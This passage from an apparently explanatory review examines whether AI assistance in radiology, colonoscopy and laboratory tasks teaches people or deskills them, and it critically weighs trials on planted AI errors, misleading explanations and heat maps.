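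In *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students’ interpretation of hip fracture*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested medical students without the AI. Thirty students in Taiwan judged whether 100 pelvic X-rays showed a broken hip. A week later, half of them judged another 100 with help from a model that highlighted suspected fractures in a heat map. Two weeks after the first test, all the students judged 100 more X-rays unaided. Those who had trained with AI improved by 9.2 points out of 100, from 75.7 to 84.9, while the others improved by 2.8.

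This is the clearest gain in an unaided test, but the AI group also had more practice, because it read 100 X-rays in the middle week while the comparison group read none. Students in the comparison group improved by 2.8 points after one set of 100 X-rays, which gives a rough idea of the effect of practice. If a second set had added as much again, the AI would account for 3.6 points of the 6.4-point difference. The 95% confidence interval for the full difference is about 0.3 to 12.5 points, so the AI's contribution could easily be zero.

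A similar trial tested a web-based chest X-ray tool called Chester with 32 medical students. Half of them could use Chester during a first exam, and then all of them took a second exam without any help. Access to Chester made no significant difference to their accuracy or confidence, but the researchers considered the result inconclusive because there were so few students.

The table compares the three trials that used X-rays and tested people without the AI.

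| | Chest X-rays, detection software | Hip fractures | Chest X-rays, Chester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 8 radiology residents | 30 medical students | 32 medical students |
| Cases read with AI | 200 | 100 | 15 |
| Task | Find five abnormalities | Fracture or no fracture | Many possible findings |
| Did the comparison group read the same cases? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lasting benefit | None detected | 6.4 points | None detected |

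*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (Shaw, Henning and Webster, 2025), a review that covers the hip fracture and Chester trials, suggests several reasons for their different results. The hip fracture students saw many more cases with AI than the Chester participants, had a simpler question to answer and used a more accurate tool.

The residents read 200 chest X-rays with software and still showed no lasting gain, so the number of cases can't be the whole explanation. Those X-rays contained 204 abnormalities, about 40 of each kind on average. The hip fracture students saw about 50 fractures with AI, which is not many more, but they had to learn only one kind of abnormality, while the residents had to learn five at once.

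The feedback students got from each model may matter more. The hip fracture model was right on 91% of its test images, and it showed a heat map only when it found a fracture. For a student in doubt, the heat map worked almost like an answer key that also showed where to look. Chester scored only 60% on the exam where students could use it, so a student who disagreed with it had little reason to assume it was right.

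The extra practice is at least as good an explanation. In both trials where the comparison group read the same cases, the researchers found no lasting benefit. Settling the question would require repeating the hip fracture trial and giving the comparison group the same 100 extra X-rays, ideally with the correct answers. That would also show whether the heat maps taught the students anything that an answer key would not.

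### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Most of the evidence from routine practice comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the video. Researchers measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

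*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

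The result is worrying, but in a before-and-after comparison, the effects of other changes made at the same time can be mistaken for effects of the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. The later patients may have been more or less likely to have adenomas than the earlier ones.

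Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. A rough calculation suggests that age was not the main cause. The endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. The share of older patients would have had to fall by almost 30 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59.

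However, researchers can adjust only for recorded factors, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study lacks data on withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Endoscopists who hurried because they had more patients could have missed more adenomas for that reason alone.

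Another possible cause is regression to the mean. A group that does unusually well in one period has often been a little lucky, and tends to do less well in the next even if nothing has changed. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. Similarly, the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male endoscopists fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the large drops at the best centres.

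In the second period, endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so the lower rate could mean that fewer of the later patients had adenomas. It could also mean that the endoscopists had become less attentive whether or not they were using the software, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A comparison group of similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped to separate these possibilities.

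Even if the AI caused the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The endoscopists still performed almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without the software in the second period, and people with decades of experience rarely lose a skill within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which physicians found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. A lapse of attention would harm patients just as much as a lost skill, but it might pass quickly once the AI was gone.

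### Two longer studies that found no decline

In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

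The seven less experienced endoscopists found such polyps in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. The apparent lasting gain is inflated because the three with the lowest detection rates at the start performed no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03). They did not adjust this ratio for differences between the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps more likely, so they could hide a small loss of skill. The six experienced endoscopists' rates hardly changed, at 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards.

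Pedersen and colleagues expected the benefit to last but found neither learning nor deskilling. For the less experienced group, though, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.79 to 1.34, which is consistent with a change from 31.9% to anywhere between about 27% and about 39%. For the experienced group, the interval runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a drop as large as the one in the Polish study (an odds ratio of 0.69). The comparison is imperfect because the Polish rate included adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres, which are easier to miss.

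Both studies may be right. When the researchers measured unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken unaided performance only while people are still using it.

Time also complicates the Norwegian result, because the less experienced endoscopists' last phase came on average 17 months after their first. People who are still learning would normally improve over that period even without the software, so an unchanged detection rate could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues found no clear effect of time on detection, but the trial had no group that went without AI throughout.

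*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, followed one hospital for three years after it installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without the software. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 endoscopists. Those with high detection rates at the start kept improving in their unaided examinations, and those with low rates stayed about the same.

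This makes it less likely that endoscopists lose skill quickly and across the board, at least where they keep working without AI part of the time. It doesn't prove that the better endoscopists learned anything from the software, since three more years of experience could have had the same effect. Sánchez treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs confirmation, because the evidence for skill loss comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the loss is.

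### A year of supervised AI use among medical students

Students who work with AI under supervision might learn more than the short experiments suggest. In *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 372 Chinese medical students at the start, middle and end of 12 months of hospital rotations. The students used diagnostic AI while senior physicians supervised them. The questionnaires covered how much students took part in AI-assisted diagnosis, how well they understood AI and how critically they thought about medical questions.

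Students who used AI more at the start tended to report more critical thinking a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their initial answers. A student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher in critical thinking at the end. The researchers attribute 38% of this association to a better understanding of AI, but their other figures give 60% (an indirect effect of 0.142 out of a total of 0.237).

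A larger problem is that the students rated themselves. Nobody tested whether they diagnosed patients more accurately, with or without AI. Students who are comfortable with the technology may think more highly of their own reasoning, and a year of using AI could raise that opinion without improving the reasoning. Physicians in the chest radiograph experiment by Prinster and colleagues didn't notice how explanations affected them, so students are unlikely to report accurately how a year of using AI affected their thinking.

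The survey also had no group without AI. Average critical thinking scores rose from 4.23 to 4.78, but medical students probably become more confident in their reasoning during any year on the wards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that conscientious or able students may both use AI more and think more critically, and that their results do not prove that AI use improves diagnostic reasoning.

Supervision may still be important. A student who disagrees with the AI often can't tell which of them is wrong, and a senior physician can settle the question immediately. In an editorial on the survey, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) consider supervision a plausible reason for the favourable result but doubt that it is enough. The association was weaker among students with little experience of technology and those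 less interested in learning for its own sake. Because every student had a supervisor, the survey can't show what supervision contributed.

### Lost practice or learned errors

None of these studies distinguishes false learning from deskilling, because they report how often people were right but not whether their unaided mistakes resembled the AI's.

An adenoma that an endoscopist overlooks during colonoscopy usually goes unrecorded, so Budzyń and colleagues could count the adenomas that endoscopists found but not describe the ones they missed. If the endoscopists had learned the software's blind spots, they should have missed mainly the kinds of growth that the software also misses, whereas a general lapse of attention should have affected all kinds. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations only if a second endoscopist examined the same patients soon afterwards.

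X-ray experiments are better suited to testing this because the researchers know the correct answer for every image. They could check whether residents who trained with the software were later more likely to miss abnormalities like the ones it had missed during that training. Li and colleagues call for future trials to test trainees on new cases without AI and to record how often they accept or override its errors. Those measurements would show whether skill had changed, but the trials would also need test cases that match the AI's typical mistakes.

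The hip fracture trial allows a rough check of whether students picked up the model's pattern of errors. On a test set with equal numbers of broken and healthy hips, the model was 91% accurate and found 98% of the fractures. It must therefore have correctly cleared only 84% of the healthy hips, so most of its errors were false alarms. The students do not appear to have learned this tendency, since they correctly cleared 83% of the healthy hips in the final test, up from 74% in the first.

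That is mildly reassuring, but students can pick up few errors from a model that is right nine times out of ten, and at the start these students raised more false alarms than the model did. The large drop in the brain tumour experiment occurred with a model that correctly identified less than half of the tumour area. Of the tools in the X-ray trials, only Chester was wrong nearly as often, and students used it for just 15 cases.

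## Laboratory experiments on errors that stay after the AI is gone

Studies in hospitals rarely show whether doctors have picked up a model's mistakes, because nobody knows exactly which mistakes the doctors saw or what they would have done without the AI. In a laboratory, researchers can control both. They invent a task, plant an error in the AI's advice, then switch the AI off and check whether people make the same error. An invented task needs no medical training, so hundreds of members of the public can take part, compared with the 8 to 32 people in each of the X-ray trials.

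### A planted error that people repeated

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each a square filled with 2,500 dark and light cells. Half of the participants learned that a sample with more dark than light cells was positive for the disease, and the other half learned the reverse. The more common colour made up 60%, 70% or 80% of the cells. Everyone first had to classify practice samples to show that they understood the rule.

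A simulated AI then displayed its verdict above each of 60 samples. It was right about 50 but wrong about the ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. A participant who had learned that dark meant diseased saw "positive" above all ten, although a careful look would have shown more light cells than dark ones.

In the first experiment, 169 psychology students did this task with or without the AI. Those with the AI misjudged 2.2 of the ten planted samples on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it, which is ordinary over-reliance. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, also tested participants after the AI was removed. The second experiment included a comparison group that never had the AI. In the third, everyone classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and half of them started with the AI.

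Vicente and Matute later repeated the test with another 243 people in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), and moved the planted error to the samples with 60% dark cells. They also warned some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how many samples of the planted type people misjudged in the three experiments that included an unaided comparison.

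| Experiment | AI on | AI switched off | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, with warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

After the AI was gone, people who had used it without a warning still made about four times as many of these errors as people who had not. Their mistakes also matched the AI's, a selective pattern that tiredness or inattention would not produce. In the 2023 experiments, participants misjudged no more than 5% of any other type of sample. In the 2026 experiment, people who worked without AI throughout found samples with 40% dark cells harder than those with 60% (13% errors against 6%). People who had used the AI without a warning found the 60% samples harder (24% errors against 6%).

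The weak model in the brain tumour experiment seems to have made scattered mistakes, and its users lost confidence. The AI in the tissue experiments, by contrast, classified at least three quarters of the samples correctly and made one consistent mistake, which people could learn as a rule. People can therefore learn a specific error from a model that is fairly accurate overall.

Many participants repeated the error even though they knew that the AI was fallible. In the third 2023 experiment, 81% said that they had noticed mistakes in its advice. In the 2026 experiment, participants who had noticed mistakes estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but many did not work out which cases the AI got wrong. Similarly, a radiologist who has read a model's accuracy figures in the manual knows roughly how often it is wrong, but not necessarily in which cases.

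People who had received the warning had a 15% error rate after the AI was switched off, exactly halfway between the rates of the unwarned group and the group without AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the transfer of the error, partly because the warned group did not differ significantly from the group without AI. But they had corrected for many comparisons, and the difference would have been significant without that correction (p of about 0.04). In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the warning roughly halved the errors.

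### A shifted boundary or a slow return to attention

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the remaining errors. People may have stopped looking closely while the AI was on and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule for telling diseased from healthy tissue.

In the second 2023 experiment, the error rate dropped by half once the AI was off, so some of the errors had come from simply relying on the label. In the third, the error rate hardly dropped and stayed high over the 40 unaided samples. It should have fallen during that phase if people had only needed time to readjust.

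The researchers also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The AI had never labelled these samples, and the rule could not classify them. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified 3.7 of the five, on average, in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for people who had not used it yet. Guessing would give 2.5. The simplest explanation is that some participants had moved the boundary between healthy and diseased, so that samples near the old boundary now fell on the wrong side. The trainee in the earlier example makes a similar shift when they start to draw the edge of the tumour further out.

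A different kind of experiment also suggests that people learn an AI's bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The correct answer was "more sad" for half of the groups, but the AI answered "more sad" for about 65% of them. On each of 300 trials, participants answered first and then saw the AI's answer. Before working with the AI, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, the share of "more sad" among their first answers rose to an average of 56.3%, and to 61.4% in the last block.

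These participants had to judge every group of faces before they saw any advice, so they could not skip looking at the faces. Their judgement still drifted gradually, as one would expect of learning. By contrast, an accurate AI improved people's judgements. However, Glickman and Sharot kept the AI in use throughout this task, so their result shows how an error builds up but not how long it would last without the AI.

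### Correct advice with incorrect reasons

The experiments described above did not include explanations. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an unusual combination in which the AI's answer was always right but its explanation was sometimes wrong.

In one experiment, 160 people in the United States were asked to tell three architectural styles apart: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Participants read a short description of each style and classified six pictures of buildings on their own. They then classified twelve more in one of four groups of 40. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct explanation and one saw the answer with an incorrect explanation. Finally, everyone classified six new buildings unaided and described each style in their own words. The session took about 15 minutes.

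The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations, which were at most three sentences long. The researchers instructed it to write incorrect explanations that mentioned things visible in the picture but justified the answer with features of another style. A participant could therefore find the mentioned feature on the building and still learn something false about the style.

The table gives the percentage of buildings that each group classified correctly. Guessing would give 33%. The scores before AI use are calculated from the gains that Spitzer and colleagues report. The last column gives the scores for the participants' descriptions of the styles, out of 100.

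| Group | Before | During AI use | Unaided afterwards | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| Answer only | 51.7 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Answer, correct explanation | 58.8 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Answer, incorrect explanation | 52.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

While the AI was on, people shown incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people shown correct ones. Some of them evidently rejected good advice because the explanation looked wrong, as participants in *Fool Me Once?* did.

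The effect on later unaided performance is much less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task. In the final test, the group given incorrect explanations scored 9.2 points lower than the group given correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 1. The researchers write that the data do not support their hypothesis about unaided performance.

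Most of the gap also existed before anyone had seen the AI. The group with correct explanations started 6.7 points ahead, probably by chance. Between the first test and the last, that group improved by 13.7 points, and the group with incorrect explanations improved by 11.2. With 40 people and six buildings each, that 2.5-point difference amounts to six correct answers out of 240.

Spitzer and colleagues put more weight on how far each group's score fell when the AI was switched off. The group with incorrect explanations lost 22.7 points, the group with correct ones 20.0 and the group without AI 9.6. But people who have followed an AI that is always right will score lower without it even if they have learned a great deal. The group that saw only the AI's answers lost 22.5 points but still finished 14 points ahead of the group without AI.

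The participants' descriptions of the styles are better evidence of harm. People who had read incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only answers (p = 0.046), but not significantly worse than the other two groups. A language model marked the descriptions, and its marks agreed well with two human raters' marks. Nobody described the styles before using the AI, though, so the groups may have differed in this ability from the start.

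Every participant with AI saw twelve buildings labelled with the correct style, and a person can learn to recognise Art Deco from examples without being able to say what defines it. This may be why people could get better at recognising the styles while describing them less well. The correct labels may have made up for much of the damage from the incorrect explanations. Correct explanations did not help people describe the styles either, since the group that saw only answers had the highest score. That group may have looked harder for the reasons because nobody had supplied any.

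### Learning a wrong answer or a wrong reason

In the tissue experiments, people learned a wrong answer from wrong advice. The building experiment suggests that even when the advice is right, people can learn a wrong reason from a faulty explanation. If so, people can learn something false from a strong model too, and making its answers more accurate will not prevent this.

In a hypothetical radiology case, a strong model correctly marks a lung nodule on a CT scan as suspicious. The nodule has a spiky edge, a recognised warning sign of cancer, and a fleck of calcium. The written rationale cites the calcium as the reason. The trainee accepts the verdict, and a biopsy confirms cancer.

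A month later, with the software off, the trainee sees a smooth nodule with a solid core of calcium. Nodules like this are usually harmless, but the trainee recommends a biopsy. The next patient has a small spiky nodule without calcium, and the trainee does not flag it.

If a weak model had called the first nodule harmless, a later scan might have exposed the mistake, and the trainee could have learned from it. When the answer is right but the reason is wrong, the biopsy result seems to confirm both, so follow-up strengthens the trainee's belief in the wrong reason. The trainee's supervisor also has no cause to intervene as long as the reports are correct.

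Tests of unaided accuracy, like supervisors, can miss wrong reasoning when it leads to the right answer. If most of the spiky nodules in a test also contain calcium, a trainee with the wrong rule will score well. The test needs some nodules with only one of these features, so that the right and wrong rules lead to different answers. Asking trainees to explain their decisions would also help. In the building experiment, this was the only unaided measure on which people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than another group that had used the AI.

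### A month of checking news with an accurate AI

People can also do worse after using an AI even when they learned nothing false from it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked people to judge whether news pictures and their headlines were real or fake. The 67 participants who completed the study attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

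Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points after the discussions. But on the new items that followed, participants were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from mistaking fake items for real ones.

The 15.3-point decline is not a reliable measure of the damage done by a month of AI use. It compares two tests that people took immediately after a session with the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still expecting help. The judgements they made at the start of each session measure lasting skill better, because two weeks had passed since they last used the chatbot. Accuracy on these judgements fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7).

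Every participant used the chatbot, so nobody knows how people would have done after a month of judging news without it. They might have become bored and careless anyway. The decline is unlikely to come from participants learning false things from wrong answers, because Rani and colleagues had removed the six items the AI got wrong beforehand. It looks more like temporary dependence or fatigue.

The experiment provides good evidence that help with one decision does not necessarily improve the next. It also shows that people's impressions are a poor guide to what they have learned. After the first session, one participant said that the AI had not taught them anything and complained that it had cited no sources. After the last session, the same person said it had taught them to compare several credible sources. The researchers counted 18 of the 67 participants as having similarly become more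 confident in the AI, although participants as a group had not become any better at spotting fakes.

### A test of what carries over

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a protocol for separating these effects. Trattner designed it for fact-checking tools and has not yet validated it in an experiment, but most of it would also work for radiology.

The protocol assigns people at random to one of four kinds of practice. Two groups practise with AI. One of them sees the AI's answer immediately, and the other has to look at the evidence and commit to a judgement first. A third group practises on similar cases without AI, and a fourth does something unrelated. One or two weeks later, everyone takes a test on new cases with the AI off. Trattner calls the main result the epistemic transfer effect:

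transfer effect = later unaided score after AI practice − later unaided score after the comparison activity

Immediately after practice, the AI groups also judge some new cases with the AI and some without it. The difference between these scores is the tool-removal cost. Despite its name, it measures only how much the AI is helping at that moment, not lost skill. Spitzer and colleagues used a similar difference to compare how far each group's performance fell.

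Trattner gives an invented example in which people score 70% on the later test after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. The transfer effect of the AI is then zero compared with ordinary practice and 10 points compared with none. A company could truthfully report that its software teaches people something, even though a hospital's trainees would have learned as much by practising without it.

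The experiments in this section meet only some of these requirements. Vicente and Matute, and Spitzer and colleagues, tested people on new cases and had comparison groups that practised without AI, but they ran the final test within minutes. Rani and colleagues tested people two weeks after their last AI use but had no comparison group.

To detect false learning, the later test would also need cases like those the AI got wrong, and cases in which a faulty explanation leads to a different answer from a sound one. Trattner points out that an assistant that is always right can't show how people handle a fallible one, and recommends varying whether the advice is correct. He also wants developers to test professional tools on the professionals who will use them.

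### From lay participants to radiologists

These experiments may not apply to clinicians, because a radiologist knows far more about scans than an online volunteer knows about Art Deco. Knowledge helps people resist bad advice, as it did for the physician in the brain tumour experiment who left the oedema out of the outline. The volunteers also had little to lose, since those in the building experiment earned a bonus of only four pence for each correct answer.

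However, the participants in the tissue experiments knew the complete rule for diagnosing the disease, had shown that they could apply it, and made hardly any mistakes without the AI. Those who first judged forty samples alone still misjudged 37% of the planted samples once the AI was on, just like those who began with it. Forty samples are much less practice than years of training, but the result makes it harder to argue that knowing how to do a task protects people from an AI's errors.

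Radiology also has many cases that no rule settles. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is the samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which people tended to classify in line with the AI's error. If radiologists do the same, the risk is greatest for findings experts disagree on, where mistakes are hard to point out.

The experiment's timing limits its relevance to clinicians more than its participants' lack of expertise does. Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence behaviour in the long term, but their participants began the unaided phase as soon as the AI was off. An error that persists for 40 samples may be gone the next day. The volunteers also saw the same error ten times within minutes, whereas a radiologist may see one once a week, with many correct cases and conversations with colleagues in between. That spacing gives radiologists more opportunity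 to correct the error, but it also makes a pattern in the errors harder to notice.

Clinicians may come to make decisions the way a model does. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, who found that a group of clinicians had unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. A single case study can't show how often this happens, but it gives some reason to think the laboratory results aren't limited to experiments with volunteers and coloured squares.

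The laboratory experiments therefore make false learning in radiologists plausible, but the error rates in the table can't be used to estimate its size. The experiments also didn't test wrong advice with an explanation, which is the combination that matters most for weak models. Vicente and Matute deliberately gave wrong advice without explanations, while Spitzer and colleagues gave explanations with advice that was always correct. Neither experiment can show whether explaining a wrong answer would have helped people reject the error or remember it.

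## Heat maps, outlines and example images when the advice is wrong

Several experiments have given clinicians wrong advice together with a visual explanation, which the laboratory experiments did not do. They show how explanations affect decisions made with the AI on screen, but only the brain tumour experiment tested what clinicians had learned from the AI. The others give only indirect evidence about false learning. A clinician who accepts a wrong answer may go on to learn it, though one who spots the mistake may learn something from rejecting it. In the tissue experiments by Vicente and Matute, people kept making part of the error they had accepted from the AI, so it helps to know whether explanations lead clinicians to accept more errors or fewer.

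### Marking the finding when the advice is right

The benefit of visual explanations is clearest when the advice is correct. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, asked 222 physicians to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and correct advice on the diagnosis, and some also had a mark showing where the abnormality was. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine did 5.7% better when the X-ray had a mark (p = 0.042). Radiologists did 3.4% better, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

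The title suggests that non-radiologists benefit more, but the two gains are close and the main analysis did not test the difference between them. A larger benefit is plausible because non-radiologists have less practice in finding abnormalities. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment can't show what effect the same marks would have next to a wrong diagnosis.

Heat maps sometimes add little even to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency heat map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not significant.

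The best evidence that heat maps help radiologists comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In this experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All the radiologists saw a score from 0 to 100 from a real model, and a score below 90 meant that the model had flagged a possible lesion. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map.

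The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of X-rays with lesions that a radiologist judges correctly and the share of X-rays without lesions that they judge correctly. It was 83.8% with heat maps and 79.1% without, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole gain came from X-rays without lesions. The radiologists must have correctly cleared about 77% of these with heat maps and about 68% without. That would spare roughly nine in 100 healthy patients a needless follow-up.

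### More agreement with right and wrong answers

The radiologists who saw heat maps agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose by 9.7 percentage points for correct answers and by 6.9 points, from 42.3% to 49.2%, for wrong ones. If the heat maps had helped them tell correct answers from wrong ones, agreement with the wrong answers should have fallen.

The heat maps may therefore have made the radiologists more willing to agree with the model in general. The model's published scores imply that it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so greater trust of any kind would have led to more correct decisions.

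The rise in agreement with correct answers is statistically reliable (p = 0.001 in a one-sided test). The researchers report no test for the five wrong answers (two missed lesions and three false alarms). Assuming the two groups were about the same size and the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in overruling with heat maps runs from a 15-point drop to a 1-point rise, so the loss could be serious or there may be none. Five X-rays are also too few to represent a model's mistakes in general.

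In a parallel experiment, heat maps had the opposite effect on wrong answers. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers checked images of circuit boards for defects with the help of another model. Heat maps raised the share of the model's wrong answers that workers overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%, a significant increase.

### How accurate a model has to be

Taken at face value, the radiologists' figures describe a trade-off that depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the model's accuracy, G the gain when it is right (9.7 points) and L the loss when it is wrong (6.9 points). Adding heat maps then changes the share of correct decisions by:

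change = p × G − (1 − p) × L

For the model in the experiment, p is 0.9 and the change is a gain of 8 points. This is more than the 4.7-point gain in balanced accuracy because healthy X-rays, where all the improvement occurred, made up most of the test. The gain and the loss cancel out when:

p = L ÷ (G + L) = 6.9 ÷ 16.6 = 0.42

Heat maps would therefore do more harm than good only if the model were right less than about 42% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, that is worse than tossing a coin, so by this calculation heat maps would improve decisions with any model that a hospital would seriously consider. But the threshold is very imprecise because L is uncertain. If the true loss is 15 points, the break-even accuracy is 61%, and if there is no loss, heat maps help at any accuracy.

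The formula assumes that G and L stay fixed as accuracy changes, which is unlikely. Radiologists who often catch a model making mistakes will probably trust it less, and a weaker model's heat maps may highlight implausible places more often. The formula also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. It compares AI with heat maps to AI without them, so a model can pass the threshold and still be worse than no AI.

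The number of errors that clinicians accept may matter more for learning than their overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right in 60 of 100 cases. At the rates in the experiment, radiologists would accept about 17 of its 40 mistakes without heat maps and about 20 with them. They would still make three more correct decisions overall with heat maps, because they would also follow more of the model's correct advice. If the increase in accepted mistakes is real, heat maps could improve radiologists' decisions while giving them more false answers to learn from.

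### Heat maps that revealed a biased model

A heat map should be most useful when a model relies on something irrelevant, such as the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians can use heat maps for this review.

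The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of these six, the advice came from a standard model, and for the other three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heat maps.

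Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each kind of advice, in percentage points.

| Model | Advice only | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. The heat maps could have had a useful benefit, but even at the upper end of the interval, clinicians would have lost about 4 points compared with working alone. The heat maps are also unlikely to have added more than 2.7 points of harm, which suggests that they did not make the models' errors much more convincing.

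The result is discouraging because these heat maps did reveal the flaw. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news item about the experiment, shows an X-ray on which the model that relied on age highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, explains that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. They had to notice that the colours lay over the bones, remember that the colours marked what had influenced the model, and conclude that its answer had little to do with the lungs. Working out that the model was using age would have taken another step. Clinicians who skip any of these steps may take the misplaced colours for noise. Radiologists might have noticed the problem more easily,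 but most of these participants were generalists.

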